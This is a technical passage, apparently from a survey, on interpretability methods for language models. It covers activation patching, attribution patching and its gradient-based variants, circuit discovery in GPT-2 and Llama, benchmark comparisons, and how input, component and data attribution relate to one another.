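The comparison used each feature's best result out of the 14 combinations of strength and direction, so it measures what a feature can do under favourable settings. In later layers, the description was based on the tokens that the feature most directly promotes or suppresses, so it is less surprising that amplifying the feature produces matching text. Both choices applied to all the methods, so they affect the absolute scores more than the ranking. On 50 examples, the automated ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings.

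A further experiment changed neurons directly in GPT-2 Large. Shafran and colleagues found a feature for each day of the week and separated the neurons that all seven features shared from those that belonged to one day only. The table shows how amplifying some of these groups changed the logits of four of the days:

| Neurons amplified | Monday | Thursday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
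| Shared by all days | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Monday only | 2.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | 4.5 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The shared neurons raised the logits of all seven days. Each day's own neurons raised that day's logit and lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. The exceptions were Saturday's neurons, which also raised "Sunday", and Thursday's, which slightly raised "Wednesday". These effects are much stronger evidence than a display of activations, because they show what the neurons do to the output. They also show why overlap between factors, as in the counting text, need not be a flaw, since the overlapping neurons may represent something the factors have in common.

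The experiments used fewer than 500 features, far fewer than large SAEs have. Memory is one obstacle to larger tests, because the method stores a strength for every feature at every token. *DUNE* (2026) used semi-non-negative factorization as a baseline and had to limit it to 400,000 tokens to fit on a graphics card. Systematic large-scale comparisons with SAEs are still scarce, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

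### Circuits of plain neurons

Factorizations and SAEs are both based on the assumption that individual neurons are a poor unit of explanation. Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026). They asked how many neurons a model needs for a task and whether SAE features would give a smaller circuit (a small part of the model that accounts for its behaviour).

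Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They scored every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B for its effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then set all other neurons to their average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. If the full model has a difference of 4, the circuit has 3.6 and the averages give 0, faithfulness is 0.9. A good circuit scores close to 1, and the model without the circuit should score close to 0.

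Earlier comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward layer, after it mixes the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, which Ecco also collects, and needed circuits only about a hundredth of the size. When they scored with integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits. This difference disappeared when they switched to RelP, a modified form of input × gradient that takes one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results.

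The result weakens the case for training an SAE before looking for circuits, at least on tasks like this one. A neuron that helps with verbs may do something unrelated in other texts, so the result doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

A second experiment looked at what neurons do when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method found 257 neurons with high scores. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of a group altered the model's top answer for five of the six. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched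 the top answer from the capital to the state.

People chose the 23 neurons and the groups by hand, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Grouping is therefore still useful. Ecco's NMF groups neurons that are active together, whether or not they affect the answer, while Arora and colleagues first selected neurons by their estimated effect. A user could combine the two methods by factorizing only the neurons with the largest estimated effects on the output.

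Ecco's code sets negative activations to zero before the factorization, which would be a problem for such a combination. Of the 23 neurons in the Dallas example, 13 have a minus sign in their labels, which apparently indicates that their negative activations carry the meaning.

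## From token scores to circuits

A circuit is the small part of a model that accounts for its behaviour on a task, and it describes the computation that token scores leave out. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

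### Which names mattered and how the model used them

A suitable target function for this task is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replaced the second "John" with a third name, such as "Sally", which left "Mary" and "John" about equally probable. Feature ablation with "Sally" as the baseline would therefore give the second "John" a score about as large as the whole logit difference. The heat map would show that the repeated name decides the answer, but not how the model uses the repetition.

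One model might raise the logit of every name in the prompt, then lower the logit of any name that appears twice. Another might raise only the logits of names that appear exactly once. Both could give "Mary" a logit of 2 and "John" a logit of −1 on the original prompt, and give both names a logit of 2 when "Sally" replaces the second "John". If the two models produce the same outputs for every prompt, no perturbation method can distinguish them. If their outputs also match for every possible embedding, integrated gradients can't distinguish them either. Any attribution method with implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues require, has this limit.

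In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the mechanism itself. They explained GPT-2 small's behaviour with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, and "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence. There, it makes the "name-mover" heads attend less to "John", so they mostly attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. GPT-2 small is therefore closer to the model that suppresses repeated names. Wang and colleagues' tests supported this explanation but also pointed to remaining gaps.

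### Activation patching

Researchers find such heads mainly by swapping activations between two runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as the one with "Sally", and save the activations.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run.
4. Record how much the logit difference changes.

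If the clean logit difference of 3 falls to 2.2 after the swap, the component has an effect of 0.8. This procedure is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation among its other names.

The swap can also put a clean activation into the corrupted run, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary". Corrupting one of them in the clean run changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one in the corrupted run brings back the whole preference for "Mary".

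The result also depends on the corrupted prompt. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) changes the second "John" to "Mary", which reverses the right answer, so the analysis compares evidence for one name with evidence for the other. Using "Sally" instead leaves the names about equal, so the comparison is with no clear preference.

Each component needs its own run, so testing all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per prompt. Circuits also include edges, the connections that carry one component's output to the input of a later one. Hanna and colleagues counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

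### Attribution patching and input × gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all these effects from gradients. Let f be the logit difference, a a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the corrupted one. For small changes,

f(a′) ≈ f(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇f(a),

so the effect of replacing a with a′ is approximately

f(a) − f(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · ∇f(a).

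One backward pass gives the gradients for every component at once. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the estimate to edges. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), takes two forward passes and one backward pass regardless of the number of edges.

The same formula works at the model's input. If a is a token's embedding x and a′ is a vector of zeros, the estimate becomes x · ∇f(x), which is input × gradient summed over the embedding's dimensions. If a′ is the embedding of "Sally", the formula estimates the result of feature ablation with "Sally" as the baseline. Hanna and colleagues describe EAP's formula as essentially identical to input × gradient with a baseline.

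The match depends on adding up the products, so it doesn't hold for Inseq's default L2 norm.

Component studies usually take a′ from a real sentence instead of using zeros. A zero activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces, so setting even an unimportant component to zero can break the model. Blanking out input words causes the same out-of-distribution problem. Taking a′ from a corrupted prompt reduces the problem, but the patched run still combines activations from two different sentences.

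### Saturation and EAP-IG

Attribution patching also has the weaknesses of gradients. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible next tokens and f is the probability of "Mary". A head adds 4 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and nothing on the corrupted one, where the names are equally likely. Replacing its clean activation with the corrupted one lowers the probability from 0.982 to 0.500, a fall of 0.482. The slope of the probability is p(1 − p), which is only 0.0177 at the clean prompt, so the gradient there predicts a fall of 4 × 0.0177 = 0.071.

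| How the effect is computed | Fall in probability |
|---|---|
| Activation patching (true effect) | 0.482 |
| Gradient at the clean prompt | 0.071 |
| Gradient at the corrupted prompt | 1.000 |
| Average gradient over 5 points | 0.388 |
| Average gradient over 50 points | 0.473 |

The gradient at the corrupted prompt is 0.25, which gives an estimate twice the true effect. Averaging gradients between the two prompts gives a much better estimate, for the same reason that integrated gradients helps at the input. Using the logit difference as the target would remove the problem in this example, because its slope is 1 everywhere, but it wouldn't help with flat regions deeper in the network.

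Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which does this averaging for every edge. It blends the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in five steps, runs the model on each blend, and multiplies the average gradient by the difference in activation. Because the blending happens at the input embeddings, an inner component's activation may not change evenly across the steps, so the edge scores may not add up to the total change in output.

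EAP-IG can also handle targets for which plain EAP fails, such as the KL divergence between the patched and original predictions. When nothing has been patched, this divergence and its gradient are both zero, so every EAP score would be zero. EAP-IG avoids this because its blended prompts give nonzero gradients. *Beyond Patching* (2026) cites the frequent use of KL divergence to evaluate circuits as a point in its favour. However, using the same measure to find and evaluate a circuit makes the evaluation partly circular, as when a deletion test evaluates an ablation method.

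Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small, including IOI, verb agreement and gender bias. They kept the edges in a circuit, gave all other edges their values from the corrupted prompt, and measured how much of the model's behaviour remained. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits based on real activation patching were sometimes better than both, so gradients can lose information even after averaging. They also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a known one and still be less faithful. An overlap with Wang and colleagues' 26 heads is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right edges.

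### Checking the estimates

In the example, the single gradient at the clean prompt almost missed an important head. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two classes of failure that cause such false negatives. They also found attribution patching significantly better than the other fast approximations they tested, and proposed two changes that improved it further.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) show how to detect bad estimates without running activation patching. If δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, the main error in the estimate is ½ δᵀHδ. Dividing the size of this error by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score. Values well below 1 suggest that the estimate is accurate, and values near 1 mean that the error may be as large as the estimate.

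At the clean prompt in the example, the estimated fall is 0.071 and the correction is 0.136, so the reliability score is 1.9. Adding the correction raises the estimate to 0.207, still less than half the true effect of 0.482. Splitting the change into two steps and correcting each one gives 0.439. Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only those with poor reliability scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step correction reduced the error by up to 82%. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on models of that size.

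They also found that the error comes mostly from how later layers respond to the changed activation. The curvature of the whole network differed from that of the patched neuron by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based only on the neuron's own activation function made the estimates worse.

### Contrastive Attribution Tracing in Inseq

Inseq can apply gradient × activation to inner layers, and Sarti and colleagues used this to look for factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL. They compared it with causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The first run is normal, the second adds noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", and the third keeps the noise but restores the original activations at one token and layer. If the probability of "Paris"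 recovers, the restored activations carried information needed for the answer. Meng and colleagues found an important site in the middle layers at the last token of the subject.

Sarti and colleagues replaced causal tracing's interventions with a gradient calculation they call Contrastive Attribution Tracing. It scores the activations at each token and layer by their contribution to the model's preference for "Paris" over a wrong answer such as "Rome". This is equivalent to attribution patching with the corrupted activation set to zero. They ran it on 1,000 factual statements, with one forward and one backward pass each, and the average pattern across tokens and layers closely matched the one from causal tracing.

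The match shows that a method that takes little compute can reproduce a general pattern. The scores for individual statements may still be wrong, since averages can agree when many single cases don't. Sarti and colleagues say that their method lacks the causal guarantees of patching. A user who relies on a particular layer's score should therefore restore or replace that layer's activation and check the effect.

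### What the libraries lack for circuit work

Captum has several methods for inner layers. `LayerGradientXActivation` computes the product used in Contrastive Attribution Tracing, and `LayerIntegratedGradients` averages gradients between a baseline activation and the real one. `LayerConductance` measures how much of the change between two inputs passes through each unit of a layer. `LayerFeatureAblation` replaces activations and runs the rest of the model again, so it can perform activation patching if the user supplies a corrupted prompt's activations as the baseline.

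This takes custom code, and the method works on layers, not on edges. Neither Captum, Ecco nor Inseq has a ready-made function for scoring edges or a collection of learned features to analyse. Three other Python libraries fill these gaps:

- TransformerLens names each internal activation in a model and lets users save, change or replace it during a run. Hanna and colleagues used it for their experiments.
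- nnsight gives similar access to ordinary PyTorch models without rebuilding them in a special format.
- circuit-tracer links learned features into attribution graphs and lets users test the graphs by changing features.

Anthropic researchers led by Emmanuel Ameisen introduced attribution graphs in 2025 as part of a method called circuit tracing. They train a "transcoder", a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a feed-forward layer using a small number of active features. For a given prompt, they replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder, hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their original values, and add an error term to correct for the transcoder's errors. The graph's nodes include features, tokens and output logits, while the CAGE graph links only pieces of text.

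An edge's weight is again activation × gradient. If a feature for a repeated name has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation lowers the input to a "say John" feature by 0.4, the edge between them is −1.2. With attention and normalization fixed, a feature's direct effect on the next feature's input is linear, so the gradient gives it exactly, with no error from saturation. The result describes the substitute model, so researchers change the features in the original model to see whether the predicted effects occur.

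With the attention weights fixed, an attribution graph can show that a head carried "Mary" to the end of the IOI sentence, but not why the head attended to "Mary" instead of "John", which is the main thing the IOI circuit explains.

### SHAP scores for learned features

The October 2026 study *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* found that scores for sparse-autoencoder features only weakly matched the effects of changing those features. It trained small classifiers to predict a film review's sentiment from these features in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, then explained the classifiers with SHAP and two gradient methods. To check the scores, it increased each feature's activation and measured how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

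For the nonlinear classifier, the three attribution methods' scores correlated more strongly with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the size of the measured effects (at most 0.28).

Average SHAP scores failed to predict the direction of the effects, but the linear classifier's simpler weights predicted it with a correlation of 0.41. Scores for individual sentences also predicted direction better than averages over many sentences, so averaging lost some of the information.

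A further test measured whether the attribution methods could distinguish the features changed by a known edit to a sentence from other features. They scored well above chance when the edit added a sentiment clause (0.79, where 0.5 is chance) but close to chance when it deleted a sentiment word (0.52). This may be because a deleted word's features become inactive, as they are in most of the sentences SHAP uses for comparison, so little difference remains to explain.

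The study has an important weakness as a test of SHAP, because the scores explain the small classifiers while the interventions test GPT-2. A feature can help a classifier recognize sentiment without much influencing whether GPT-2 writes "wonderful", so some of the disagreement may come from explaining one model and testing another.

### Gradients and learned scores on the MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits. Its circuit track has 12 model-task pairs, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B and tasks including indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks the model's components. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, replaces the activations of the rest with those from a different prompt, and measures how much of the logit difference remains.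 The main score is the area under the curve of these measurements plotted against the percentage kept.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the ranking directly instead of computing it from gradients. Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a random number of components, k.
2. Mostly keep the k components with the highest scores, and mostly replace the others with their activations from the other prompt.
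3. Measure how well the model still gives the right answer.
4. Adjust the scores to improve the result.

Training over many values of k produces one ranking that has to work for both small and large circuits. The method is named after Russian dolls because each circuit contains all the smaller ones. In September 2026 the method led the MIB leaderboard with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. On the public test set it also significantly outperformed every baseline that Arora and colleagues tuned, including input × gradient, integrated gradients and AttnLRP.

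The learned scores are closely linked mathematically to the gradient methods. The gradient in the first training step equals input × gradient on the partly masked model. After one step of simple gradient descent, the expected scores equal those of integrated gradients, except that the two methods weight the points on the path differently. The remaining steps can account for how components work together. Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem about complete and linear methods does not apply to their method, because it optimizes the task itself and needs only an ordering of the components.

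The size of the lead is misleading, however. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so an average of 5.6 means that many circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model did. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that count against that answer. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw and add a second measure, which counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On that measure, their standard method was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component, so integrated gradients remains competitive for finding small circuits that preserve the answer.

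### Backup heads and other interactions

Scoring components one at a time can also reverse the ranking of the IOI heads. GPT-2 small has backup name movers that take over when the main ones stop working. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured both groups by activation patching:

| How the effect is measured | Main name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|
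| Other heads free to respond | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Sets of later heads held at their clean values | 1.16 | 0.60 |

Patching the main heads has little effect because the backups compensate. Holding later components at their clean values prevents this, and the main heads then rank above the backups. Redundant clues in a prompt cause a similar problem, but deleting one doesn't change the others, whereas removing a head can change how other heads behave. Better gradients can't correct the misleading ranking, because even exact activation patching produces it.

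Vaidyanathan and colleagues built JuntaLearner, which patches sets of heads together and learns which sets matter. They tested it on five tasks with each of three models. Besides faithfulness, they measured removal (how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is patched) and specificity, which subtracts the average damage to other tasks. All three scores give more weight to small circuits, and higher is better.

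| Method | Faithfulness | Removal | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Activation patching, signed | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Activation patching, absolute values | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
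| EAP-IG, absolute values | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scored almost the same as patching each head separately. Its larger lead comes from settings that Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose using the same scores the table reports. Holding all later heads at their clean values, which corrected the IOI ranking, lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. The backup heads clearly show that a score can be misleading, but the benchmark is only weak evidence that correcting for interactions generally produces better circuits. JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage in speed on Llama 3.1 8B, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task and patching every head took 97 minutes.

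EAP did better than EAP-IG here, unlike in Hanna and colleagues' tests, so averaging gradients along a path is not guaranteed to help. The two studies use different models and measures, and this one ranks whole heads instead of edges. Ranking heads by their signed scores worked better than ranking them by absolute value, which does not distinguish heads that support the answer from heads that oppose it.

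### Are circuits consistent and specific?

A circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) should contain mostly the same components from one IOI sentence to the next, and removing it should harm IOI more than arithmetic. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both expectations on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they computed a circuit made up of the top-scoring 10% of components. They then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

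The first result column below gives the median share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. The second gives the average accuracy loss from removing a task's own circuit minus the average loss from removing another task's circuit. RelP is the modified form of input × gradient from the study of neuron circuits.

| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Shared across examples | Extra damage to own task |
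|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of large components were consistent but hardly specific. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole feed-forward blocks. Circuits of neurons changed from one example to the next but were specific, except on IOI, where removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged. In an initial test on Gemma 2, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons, so they didn't resolve the conflict between consistency and specificity.

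The scoring method made a large difference too. For the same task, the circuits of large components found by EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by 0.23 on average, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A list of components from one method may therefore reflect that method more than the task.

These results don't contradict Wang and colleagues' account of IOI, which describes what the heads do as well as listing high-scoring components. Tigges and colleagues found that a description of what heads do can be more stable than a list of components. In Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, different heads sometimes took over a role during training, but the overall procedure for IOI stayed much the same.

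### One attribution problem or several

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that input, component and data attribution are versions of one problem. Data attribution estimates how a model's output depends on individual training examples. All three assign scores to the parts of something, and researchers have developed similar methods for each under different names:

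| Technique | Input | Model components | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change one part | Occlusion | Causal tracing | Leave one example out and retrain |
| Average over many combinations | SHAP | Neuron Shapley | Data Shapley |
| Use a gradient | Gradient × input | Attribution patching | Compare training and test gradients |
| Use second derivatives | Integrated Hessians | None listed | Influence functions |
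| Fit a linear model | LIME | COAR | Datamodels |

This view is useful in practice because a solution for one kind of attribution may work for another. EAP-IG took its averaging from input attribution. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues suggested using second derivatives for components, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* used them in its correction a year later. Weaknesses such as saturation and redundancy also carry over. A deletion test can miss a clue that is repeated in the input, and backup heads may cause the same problem when testing components.

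Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that the fields have benefited from developing separately, with their own goals and standards of comparison. They also accept that the three kinds of score measure different things. For example, input attribution may show no reliance on a sensitive word even when component attribution finds neurons that encode a biased pattern.

The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* emphasizes that difference more. It recommends input attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, but considers it insufficient on its own for explaining the model's internal computation. Tigges and colleagues likewise say that input attributions can show only which tokens a model uses, and may be unreliable even for that. The survey adds that attribution begins to overlap with mechanistic methods when researchers apply it to internal activations.

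The two positions are compatible because one is about how to compute scores and the other is about what the scores explain. Input × gradient can be derived from activation patching, which supports Zhang and colleagues on the mathematics. But neither a token score nor a component score is a mechanism. An effect of 0.8 shows that a head matters for choosing "Mary". To call it a name mover, researchers also have to examine where it attends, what it writes to the output and what happens when they change its input.

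That extra work limits what circuit analysis can cover. According to the survey, most circuit-discovery methods explain the generation of one specific token, and it remains difficult to summarize the computation behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. Even a mechanism that passes causal tests may be only one of several that produce the behaviour, and changing it may not control the behaviour. For a long answer, token scores can help a researcher choose the few steps worth patching.
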